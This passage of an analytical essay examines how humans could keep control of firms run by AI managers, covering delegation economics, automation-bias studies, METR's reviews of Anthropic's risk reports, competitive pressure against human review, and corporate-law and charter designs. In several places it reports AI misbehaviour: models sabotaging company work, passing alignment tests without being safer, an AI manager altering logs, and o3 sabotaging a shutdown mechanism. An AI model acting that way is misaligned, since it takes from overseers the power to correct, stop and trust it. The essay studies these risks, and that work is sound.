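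The fund would weight each representative's estimate by the size of the investor's stake. Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their representatives estimate the chance that each investor would support a merger at 90%, 20% and 40%. The weighted average is 59%. The fund could cast 59% of its votes for the merger, or all of them. Fulay and colleagues hope that representatives will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had time to study the question properly.

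This proposal has not yet been tested. Fulay and colleagues suggest checking the predictions against votes that investors actually cast. They also warn that representatives may predict some groups' views less accurately than others', and that investors who hand over their votes may lose interest. Luigi Zingales and colleagues propose that about 150 randomly chosen investors discuss the issues and write guidelines for the fund's managers. That would take more of the investors' time, but it would give them practice in making judgments.

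AI representatives would spare shareholders much of the work of reading company documents, which is an obstacle for small investors, but they would not give shareholders facts that the company left out. Shareholders also vote on few questions, and at a company with a controlling founder their votes may not affect the result.

A board or a founder with real power would gain more from an AI adviser that examined the firm's own records. Suppose an adviser understands 60% of decisions, and the owners follow its advice on those and approve the rest. If the manager's *c* is 0.3 and the adviser's is 0.9, the owners' benefit is 0.65, about twice what they get when they study 5% of decisions themselves. If the adviser's *c* is also 0.3, the benefit is 0.29, slightly less than they would get without it. Two systems built on the same model might well share faults, so owners would have good reason to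 buy the manager and the adviser from different developers.

Companies have barely begun to use AI in the boardroom this way. Fagan gives one example, International Holding Company in the United Arab Emirates, which has an AI observer on its board. An AI observer can compare what directors hear in one meeting with what they heard a year earlier. But if it has access only to the board's papers, it depends on the managers for information as much as the directors do.

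### Is an AI manager easier to replace?

Removing a human chief executive can involve a large payoff, a long search and a fight with loyal staff. Aghion and Tirole treat these as costs of taking back delegated authority. If stopping a project costs $20 million, owners will put up with any mistake that costs them less. If they could switch to another AI system for $200,000, they would have reason to correct much smaller mistakes. An AI system would also have no staff who might follow it to a competitor.

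This is probably the strongest reply to the pessimists, because it directly addresses whether humans can have their decisions carried out. But it assumes that the owners know when to act. Owners who understand only 5% of decisions will rarely notice a $1 million mistake, even if correcting it would cost little. They also need a better system to switch to. If only a few developers supply suitable systems, and those systems behave alike, a replacement may make the same choices.

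Switching might also be difficult. An AI manager that had run a firm for ten years would hold most of the firm's working knowledge, such as why the firm avoided a certain supplier. A company that dismisses a chief executive can usually rely on deputies and staff for a few months, but an AI-run firm may have nobody to take over during the switch unless its owners have kept some people trained for it or have a second system ready.

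### How carefully people check AI recommendations

Owners who keep a right of approval need to know whether people notice an AI system's mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI tools of differing quality. The recruiters with better tools made less accurate assessments than those with worse ones. They spent less time on the applications and were more likely to accept the tool's recommendation automatically. Aghion and Tirole's model, in which people put in less effort when they trust the agent, predicts something close to this.

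Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. If AI takes over the junior work through which people gain experience, fewer reviewers will become even that accurate.

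People can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. So human reviewers do not always approve what an AI system recommends, but owners need them to reject the bad recommendations and accept the good ones, which these experiments suggest is difficult.

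All three experiments predate the AI systems of 2026, and they used questions whose answers the researchers could check. Directors face a harder task, because they may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was a good idea, and they never learn what would have happened if they had refused it. But directors can take longer over a decision than a radiologist can over a scan, and they can ask for a second opinion.

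### What outside reviewers learned about Anthropic

Reviews of Anthropic by the evaluator METR in 2026 show how hard it is to judge an AI company from outside. METR examined safety and the pace of research, not profits or strategy, and people still run Anthropic. But like an uninformed owner, METR had to decide whether to believe a well-informed party's account of itself.

METR's access varied between reviews. In March, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. In May, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems automating its research was low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and considered a survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring,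 and METR had seen only some of it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, on a single document, the internal version of a report from August. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its July models low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than good safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

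METR had far more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August and October, its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. Even with this access, they could not give a precise estimate. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

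The study also showed how much the public had missed. In its public report in August, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea how close the company was to a factor of two. In a companion review of the report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations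 for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

METR had information but no vote, and most of Anthropic's investors had not seen the private report. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot withdraw. METR acknowledges the social ties. The criticism of its authority is correct, since METR could not have made Anthropic change anything. Still, METR published several conclusions unwelcome to the company, and it could tell readers when redactions affected its findings. A reviewer like this would be more useful to owners who could appoint it themselves and act on its reports.

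More access would solve only part of the problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing the tests. Cotra therefore worries about relying on evaluators' private judgment, which other researchers can't check or build on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, much of the evidence about an AI system's aims is still soft information, even for people who can see all of it.

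An AI-run firm would also have few employees to interview, so reviewers would have to rely on records and the AI systems' own accounts. Records could be a better source than human memory, because software can log every message and payment. But reviewers would need other AI systems to read so many records, and would need to know that the firm's AI manager could not alter the logs or choose what went into them.

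## Which market forces would wear human control away?

Special shares protect a firm's controllers from its investors, but they do not stop customers from moving to a cheaper or faster rival, so control rights protect least against competition for customers. Control can also weaken because a firm needs capital, founders and staff want to sell their shares, or investors let AI decide how to vote.

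### Losing the market to firms without human review

Suppose two groups of firms sell the same product. In one group, people review the AI systems' important decisions. In the other nobody does, so those firms act sooner, spend less and grow faster. If the supervised firms start with a share *s* of the market and their annual growth rate is lower by *d*, their share falls to half after

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) / *d*

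years, with growth compounding continuously. If they start with 90% of the market, the top line is about 2.2.

| Supervised firms grow more slowly by | Years until they have half the market | Years until they have a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 220 | 439 |
| 5 points a year | 44 | 88 |
| 10 points a year | 22 | 44 |
| 20 points a year | 11 | 22 |

The supervised firms may not notice much wrong. If their sales grow by 5% a year and their rivals' by 10%, their own sales still rise ninefold over the 44 years in which they lose their lead.

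The calculation assumes that the growth gap lasts, that customers don't care who made the decisions, and that no firm changes its methods. The last assumption probably makes the estimated decline in human control too slow, because a firm that is losing market share can drop human review within a few months instead of shrinking.

Firms might give up human control even if they all saw the harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers with AI and know exactly how much the lost wages will reduce consumer spending. They still automate more than would be best for them as a group, because each company keeps its own savings and bears only part of the fall in spending. Firms could drop human review for the same reason, since each would keep all the money it saved and share the resulting risks with everyone else.

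### What could slow this down

A firm with few rivals can pay for review out of its profits. If review costs 2% of revenue and the firm earns a 20% margin, its owners can afford the review as long as they can maintain that margin.

Some customers may also insist on human review. Suppose these customers, such as hospitals and banks, make up 30% of the market and buy only from supervised firms. With a growth gap of 5 points in the rest of the market, supervised firms now take 54 years to fall to half the total market, and they never fall below 30%.

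Costly AI errors could cancel unsupervised firms' advantage. If each year one in ten of these firms made a mistake that destroyed half its business, the group would lose about 5% of its size, enough to offset a 5-point gap. To offset a 20-point gap, more than one in three would have to make such a mistake every year.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that competition makes it rational for a firm to deploy AI that nobody has checked, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. Legal liability can shift the cost of harm to outsiders back to the firm, and insurers can charge less to firms that check their systems. Catalini and colleagues also expect trustworthy checking to become a selling point as cheap AI makes unchecked output abundant. But liability is limited by what a firm can pay. A company worth $1 billion that causes $50 billion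 of damage can pay for only 2% of it, and its insurer will usually have capped the cover as well.

### Do firms with more human review perform worse?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company reached the target ten months later. By then the volume of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also looked less closely, as the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

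An internal target and a shortage of reviewers' time were enough to reduce human review at this company, even without a rival taking its customers. The company also saw no obvious drawback, since its engineers reversed no larger a share of changes than before. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied an unusually favourable case, a company that put no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools.

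Other data suggest that time spent on review can offset most of the gains from AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises figures that the company Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes, but reviews took 91% longer, and companies did not release software measurably faster or more reliably. These results could give managers a reason to cut review, but doing so might have made the software worse, since bugs also rose by 9%.

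*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the Chinese retailer Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. Some handled every chat themselves, while others let an AI agent take the standard ones and stepped in when it failed. The chats that the agent started were shorter, but customers rated them clearly lower. Workers could fix the problem when it was technical, but had less success once the customer was angry. Across all chats, service became faster without a material change in quality, partly because workers could give more attention to the difficult cases. The experiment had no group in which the agent worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the supervision helped.

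Human review may become harder to justify commercially as AI improves. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Once an AI system outperforms people at a task, a human reviewer could therefore make the work worse as well as slower. A reviewer who makes a firm's decisions slightly worse on average may still be worth having, because they may be the only person able to stop a disastrous one.

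Cost also gives firms a reason to drop human checks as AI improves. If a check costs $5 and the AI system makes one error in 20 decisions, the firm spends $100 for each error it could catch. If the system makes one error in 1,000, the firm spends $5,000. A firm that loses $1,000 from a typical error would pay for the checks in the first case and drop them in the second. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. It also shows why dropping the checks could be a mistake for society. If AI triples the number of applications an agency reviews, and better screening makes the agency half as likely to get each one wrong, it will still approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

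Reviewers may also become less able to do the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems wears down the skills oversight requires, and that current agent products make this worse. Fagan expects boards to lose their role in a similar way, because directors remain essential only while people are at least competitive with machines at monitoring.

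None of these studies compares whole firms that differ only in how much human review they use, so the size of the growth gap is unknown. In markets where errors are expensive, supervised firms could grow faster. The software company's experience suggests that firms will cut human review when they see no immediate harm, even if this later proves unwise.

### Paying for computing power

Anthropic's finances show how much capital a leading AI developer needs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate, which Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion a quarter.

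Anthropic must pay part of this even if it uses less computing than it expected. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum payments to three cloud companies at $276.2 billion. Google is due the most, about $121 billion, followed by Amazon with $110 billion and Microsoft with about $45 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem. Other commitments are easier to end. For example, either side can cancel a deal worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, itself a rival developer, on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027.

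Anthropic is committed to paying billions for computing, but its customers can leave whenever they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Fixed bills make a slowdown expensive. Suppose a developer has $100 of revenue, a fixed computing bill of $55 and other fixed costs of $35. If more careful human review delays its products and cuts revenue by 10%, its $10 profit disappears.

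In an ordinary company, raising this much capital would also dilute the founders' votes. Anthropic has largely avoided this. Alongside its listing it sold $26 billion of stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and all of it was non-voting. But several suppliers also have contractual rights that their shares do not give them:

- Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, but it can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them.
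- Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity.
- Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. Rijo reports that they carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach.

These terms reward growth. If Anthropic's founders held back a profitable model for six months so that people could study it first, the company might miss a revenue target and lose access to Google's money when it needed it most. Interest on Broadcom's notes compounds quarterly, so an unpaid note would double in just under eight years at 9% and in about five and a half at 13%. If a company can't pay its debts, its creditors and a bankruptcy court can take over decisions that its founders' votes used to settle.

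Zinner stresses that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, which it has not published. Mowshowitz counted about $131 billion on hand in October, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing. Together these would cover the coming year's commitments three and a half times, even without any revenue. Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, so they would also hurt themselves by depriving it of money.

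Most AI-run firms would need far less capital than this. A shop or newsletter that rents its AI system by the month doesn't need to raise money for chips. Its suppliers could still raise their prices, but its owners would rarely have to give investors or lenders any power over the business.

### Founders and staff who want to sell

People who hold shares in an AI company may care a lot about the price on the day they sell. At the listing price of $83, each Anthropic founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion. Suppose employees own 10% of a company worth $500 billion, and dropping human review would raise its value by 4%. Together they would gain $2 billion, and those planning to leave soon would have little reason to worry about what happened after that.

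There is little sign so far that this has weakened control at Anthropic. Caproasia notes reports in February 2026 of a planned employee share sale at a $350 billion valuation. In the November listing and the private sale alongside it, existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock, less than 2% of the total. Even large sales would not end the founders' majority.

This pressure should weaken as a firm relies more on AI, because it will have fewer employees to pay in shares. But that also leaves fewer people who might object when the founders cut human review to raise the firm's price before a sale.

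### Investors who let AI decide their votes

Large fund managers vote on tens of thousands of proposals a year. Long before AI could do this work, they delegated much of it to proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. Daly (2026), a senior SEC official, complained in the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* that the habit of voting every share had given these firms power over companies in which they owned no shares.

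JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, stopped using proxy advisers for American votes in January 2026. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes a report that JPMorgan's own AI platform, Proxy IQ, would analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings and recommend votes to portfolio managers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that the bank had only made itself the new gatekeeper. People at JPMorgan still make the final decision. Daly has said that AI able to carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgment (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). But a manager with thousands of recommendations to approve has the same problem as the board that could study only 5% of decisions.

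Investors have a financial reason to delegate their votes to AI. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model trained on American shareholder votes. For each proposal, the model predicted how the share price would react over three days if the proposal passed and if it failed, then recommended the outcome with the better predicted reaction. In close votes, share returns were about one percentage point higher when the outcome matched the recommendation. An investor who followed such a model would vote for costly human oversight only if the model predicted that the share price would do better with it than without it. The model was also more likely than the leading proxy advisers to oppose environmental and social proposals.

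AI advice could benefit shareholders too. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther used an AI model to apply the guidelines of the proxy adviser ISS, and it matched ISS's recommendations on 79% of shareholder proposals. The model disagreed with ISS more often at companies that had hired a governance consultant, which is often the proxy adviser itself, so the model may have avoided a conflict of interest.

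General chatbots look less dependable. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked four of them how to vote in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. The chatbots sided with the company 37% of the time on average, against 56% for ISS. In 38% of the contests, a chatbot changed its recommendation when asked the same question again. Nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited were press releases. Estin, Capuano and Fallati work for a communications consultancy that would gain if clients wanted to influence AI. The contests were also already over, so the chatbots may have found later news about them. Still, an AI system managing a firm could write press releases to suit the AI systems that advise its shareholders, and the managing and advising systems might run on the same underlying model.

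Some investors may stop making voting decisions. In December 2026 the SEC said that managers of index funds and similar products can agree with clients to abstain, or to vote in the same proportions as other shareholders (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). Either choice would give more power to shareholders who still decide for themselves how to vote. If index funds held 30% of a company's votes and copied the rest, a founder with a little over 35% would win every time, even if all the other shareholders were opposed.

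Other investors are choosing to have more say. By July 2026, 507,000 people had picked a voting policy for their Vanguard funds, up from 82,000 a year earlier. But the most popular choice, with 38% by value, was to follow the recommendations of each company's board. In an AI-run firm, those recommendations might rest on what the AI manager had told the board, in which case these investors' votes would add no independent check.

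Delegation matters less while a founder holds a majority, because outside votes then rarely decide anything. It would matter more once the founders had left and only scattered shareholders could replace the board.

### Safe from investors, exposed to rivals

Suppose a company makes $2 billion of profit after spending $500 million a year on human oversight of its AI systems. Investors who could replace the board might do so to save that money, but a founder with a majority of the votes can stop them. If the founder owns 5% of the equity, the oversight costs the founder $25 million a year and the other shareholders $475 million. Shares with extra votes therefore let a founder keep humans in charge mostly at other shareholders' expense, which some of them may consider unfair.

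Suppose a rival with no such oversight offers a similar product for 25% less. If the founder's company matches the price and sells the same amount, it loses $500 million a year. At that price, it would break even without the oversight. The founder still has every vote, but must choose between losing money, losing customers and giving up the oversight.

The votes attached to special shares protect human oversight only if the founder wants it. A founder who never wanted it could cancel it to save $500 million, and investors who thought it prevented expensive lawsuits could not overrule the founder. This supports Renta's warning that weaker shareholder rights could leave the future of AI to a few individuals.

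Anthropic dropped one of its safety commitments in February 2026 and named its rivals as a reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

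Anthropic was still privately held at the time, so no public shareholder could have demanded the change. That fits the idea that competitors can change a company's behavior even when its investors cannot. But the company's own explanation is not conclusive, because it was also raising large sums, and blaming rivals is less awkward than admitting to commercial motives. The new policy also added commitments, such as publishing risk reports and having outsiders review some of them.

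In the filing that set out the founders' voting majority, Anthropic also told investors, in Mowshowitz's reading, that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI, and that it would not slow down on its own beyond a few measures such as hosting outside evaluators. If the founders agree with one another, no shareholder can outvote them, but they do not expect to set the pace of development alone.

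## What would laws and charters have to add?

Company law already requires most corporations to have humans at the top, but it does more to ensure that a person holds an office or is liable for debts than to ensure that the person makes any decisions. A charter could go further by giving people rights over a firm's information, its money and the AI system that manages it. Some gaps need legislation, because a charter binds one company but not its competitors.

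### Which jobs must a human hold?

Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine. But the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows a board with a single member, and it lets directors act without a meeting if they all consent electronically. One person who clicks "approve" on whatever the AI manager sends would satisfy these rules, although stock exchanges demand more of listed companies.

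Britain also requires at least one human director. In Germany, the requirement extends to the management board that runs a stock corporation, whose members must all be natural persons. Delaware does not require officers, such as the chief executive, to be natural persons. Some companies elsewhere have already given software executive titles. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) lists Tang Yu, the AI chief executive of a Chinese technology company, though the job title is little evidence of who makes the decisions.

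Delaware's limits on delegation do not help much either. A committee of directors can use most of the board's powers, but it cannot approve a merger or change the bylaws. These limits cover what directors delegate to one another, not the work an AI system does under them, because the law requires only that the business be run "by or under the direction of" the board. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors must manage the company or oversee its managers, and courts defer to those who do so loyally and carefully. A board that let an AI system run everything would probably meet that standard if it read the system's reports carefully.

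The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and well-chosen experts. Lawmakers wrote this protection with human informants in mind. If an AI manager's reports count as company records, directors could be safe from liability even when their only source was the system they were supposed to supervise. A legislature could fix this by protecting directors only if they also had an independent source.

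Another gap is that the charter can move the board's powers to some other "person or persons". The statute omits the word "natural" here, and companies count as persons in law, so a charter might give those powers to a separate company that software controls. A court could well refuse to allow this, since it would make the rule about human directors pointless, but the text doesn't settle the question.

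The same exception is useful to people who want a veto. The law firm Morris James summarises a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis. The day before its shares began trading, Moelis had signed a contract with its founder that required the board to get the founder's approval for 18 kinds of action. The judge, Laster, held that the statute overrides market practice, and that it lets a charter, but not a private agreement, take such powers from the board. Delaware's legislature loosened the rule later that year. In another opinion, the Delaware Courts accepted that a similar approval right could be valid in a commercial contract. A veto over an AI manager's decisions still seems safest in the charter, with supporting promises from the firm's bank and computing supplier in ordinary contracts.

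### Could software run a company with nobody in it?

The rule about human directors applies to corporations. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. Its owners are called members, and a private operating agreement sets its internal rules. Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that American law already lets software control an LLC without any human involvement. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and writes an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever a particular software system decides. The founder transfers the software and its equipment to the LLC, then resigns. The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, but no member is left to overrule the software.

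Critics dispute the last step. By default, many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set time, often 90 days. According to Bayern, Scherer (2018) argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that an LLC without members stops being an LLC, because New York's statute defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition doesn't apply where the context requires otherwise, that the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members, and that Virginia's law provides for LLCs that start with none. Another critic, Lynn LoPucki, objected to the consequences and thought human survival might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

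Courts could side with the critics without changing much, because a variant keeps the human members but removes their power. Suppose an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen almost at random, and 990 must agree before anyone can change the software's instructions. The founder pays 20 of them in advance to vote no. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the LLC has 1,000 human owners who can never change those instructions. Bayern, writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019), asks whether such a company differs from one with no members. Only one state would have to allow this arrangement, since other states generally accept the internal rules of a company's home state.

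A founder who stays on as the sole member of an ordinary LLC can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time. Bayern treats this as a defect because the software then depends on the founder's cooperation, but for someone who wants human control, this power is worth protecting. Where software makes a company's decisions, a law could prohibit any agreement that takes away the members' right to change the software's instructions by majority vote. The law should apply only to such companies, because investors in ordinary businesses often have good reasons to want a supermajority.

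Humans might also lose control without anyone planning it. An earlier post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2016) warned that useful systems could make people complacent and end up running companies in practice. Programmers might then be the only people with real influence, and company law barely covers them. If the owners disappeared, Fagan proposes giving a system on a cloud server to the first party that gained access and took custody of it, with a bounty if nobody wanted it. That would put a human owner back in charge, but the rule would favor speed and technical skill in choosing that owner.

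### Naming a human and letting one decide

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the laws Idaho and Utah have passed against AI personhood. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* describes Utah's law as barring state officials from granting AI any form of personhood, and Paul, Weiss' *The Personhood Predicament* lists an Ohio bill that would also declare AI systems nonsentient. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) argues that personhood could shield AI companies from liability for the harm their systems cause, which is one practical worry behind such measures. But these laws only stop AI from holding rights in its own name, and in Bayern's scheme the software doesn't need any rights because the LLC holds them.

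In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI would run. Their concern is that when a swarm of agents from several developers causes harm, nobody may be able to tell which agent did it or for whom. Under their plan, every significant act would carry a digital signature linking it to an A-corp, and a public registry would link the A-corp to its owners. Many states currently do not require an LLC to disclose its owners.

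In an A-corp, the AI manager would hold the master key, which would let it sign any contract, spend the company's money and give other agents narrower permissions, such as buying supplies for up to $100. Arbel and colleagues think it will become impractical for people to control such systems fully, so they want the law to give AI managers their own reasons to behave. If an A-corp harmed someone, it would pay damages, leaving its managers with less money and computing power for their goals. The owners would normally risk only their stake. They could still take the money out and close the company, though they might not want to while it was profitable.

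In 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a similar proposal, a bill to create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, in which human shareholders are optional. The company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Anyone who ultimately benefits from its ownership would also have to be disclosed, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, which quotes critics who fear "programmed impunity". The president's office, the Presidencia de la Nación, answers that legal personhood is a well-tested tool for giving an organisation its own assets and putting its legal obligations in one place. The proposal was still a bill in late September, when Culshaw (2026) reported on the alarm it had caused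 in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*. Unlimited liability gives the promoter a strong reason to pay attention, but it does not in itself give anyone the power to overrule the AI system.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to protecting a human decision. Mirishli (2025), in *The Role of Legal Frameworks in Shaping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Use*, explains that the Act sorts AI systems by risk and requires human oversight of high-risk ones, including some that companies use in employment and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard its output and stop it. But the duty applies to particular uses, so it can cover software that ranks job applicants and may not cover software that decides to buy a competitor.

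| Rule | Which human it requires | Must that human be able to overrule the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's rule on directors | At least one director | Yes on paper, but the director can approve everything |
| State bans on AI personhood | None | No |
| A-corp proposal | Disclosed owners | Only by withdrawing the money or closing the company |
| Argentina's bill | A representative and a liable promoter | Not through liability alone |
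| EU AI Act | An overseer for high-risk uses | Yes, for those uses |

None of these rules makes a human study a decision before the firm carries it out.

### Rights that reach daily operations

People who supervise an AI-run firm need information that doesn't pass through its AI manager. A charter could give them direct access to bank statements, the computing supplier's logs and customers' complaints, along with their own staff and budget. The nearest public equivalent is an Illinois law signed in July 2026. It will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers the companies that build the most advanced models, so a shop or a haulier that rents one would not need an audit. An auditor without a vote also depends on somebody else to act on its findings, as METR did at Anthropic.

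Supervisors also need a say in which AI system manages the firm. Choosing it resembles appointing a chief executive, except that the manager can change without any appointment. A supplier may update the model overnight, or an engineer may retrain it on last year's sales or edit its standing instructions. A charter would have to name each of these events. The closest precedent is the power of OpenAI's safety committee to stop a model's release. But supervisors who have only a veto are stuck with the system already in place, so they also need the power to order a replacement. The veto would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

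Spending limits are easier to enforce, because a bank can apply them. Skyfall's software already holds some payments for the owner's approval. Under Arbel and colleagues' plan, the other party to a deal could check an agent's permission in the registry, and a transaction above the limit would fail like a card payment above a credit limit. Such a check is more dependable than an instruction the AI manager has to remember, as the San Francisco shop's forgotten attendance policy suggests. But a limit on single payments is easy to get around, even by accident. A hundred payments of $50,000 come to $5 million, and a ten-year lease may cost nothing on the day of signing. So the limits also have to cover daily totals and the length of contracts. Humans would also have to hold the master key, which reverses the A-corp design.

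The power to stop an AI system must work without the system's cooperation. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which Palisade Research, a safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The EU's oversight duty includes a power to halt a high-risk system, but halting it does not complete deliveries already under way. The more a firm depends on its AI manager, the more a shutdown costs and the less willing anyone will be to order one. A usable power needs a bank and a computing supplier that follow instructions signed by humans, and a second system or trained people to take over.

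Finally, someone outside the firm should be able to enforce all this. State attorneys general can do this at OpenAI because a charity controls it, but most AI-run firms would be ordinary businesses with no such supervisor. Legislation would have to give a regulator, or a wider group of shareholders and customers, the right to go to court.

### A design for a logistics firm

Imagine a Delaware corporation that moves goods for retailers. It has revenue of $400 million a year and makes $20 million of profit after paying for human oversight. An AI system sets the routes and prices, hires hauliers and leases warehouses. Its charter and contracts contain these terms:

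- **Control share.** A purpose trust with five trustees owns one share with no claim on profits. The share elects three of the five directors, and the trust must agree to any change in these terms.
- **Oversight office.** Six people, with an AI adviser from a different developer, read the firm's records directly. The charter gives them 0.5% of revenue, or $2 million.
- **Choice of manager.** The trust can refuse a change to the AI manager and can order its replacement.
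- **Money.** The AI manager can pay up to $250,000 at a time and $1.5 million a day. Longer or larger commitments wait for a person.
- **Stopping.** The AI manager's authority to spend expires every week unless two of three human keyholders renew it. A backup system runs one depot for a day each quarter, so that people know it works.
- **Enforcement.** A regulator receives the office's reports and can ask a court to enforce the terms.

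The Delaware Code protects the first item, because only the class of stock that elects a director can remove that director without cause. The last item would need a new law.

Suppose 600 decisions a year need a person's approval. Six people working 220 days each could spend about two days on each decision. If the firm tripled in size, it might send them 1,800 decisions, but their budget would triple too. In the earlier model of authority, the board's budget did not grow with the firm, so the board fell behind as the firm sped up.

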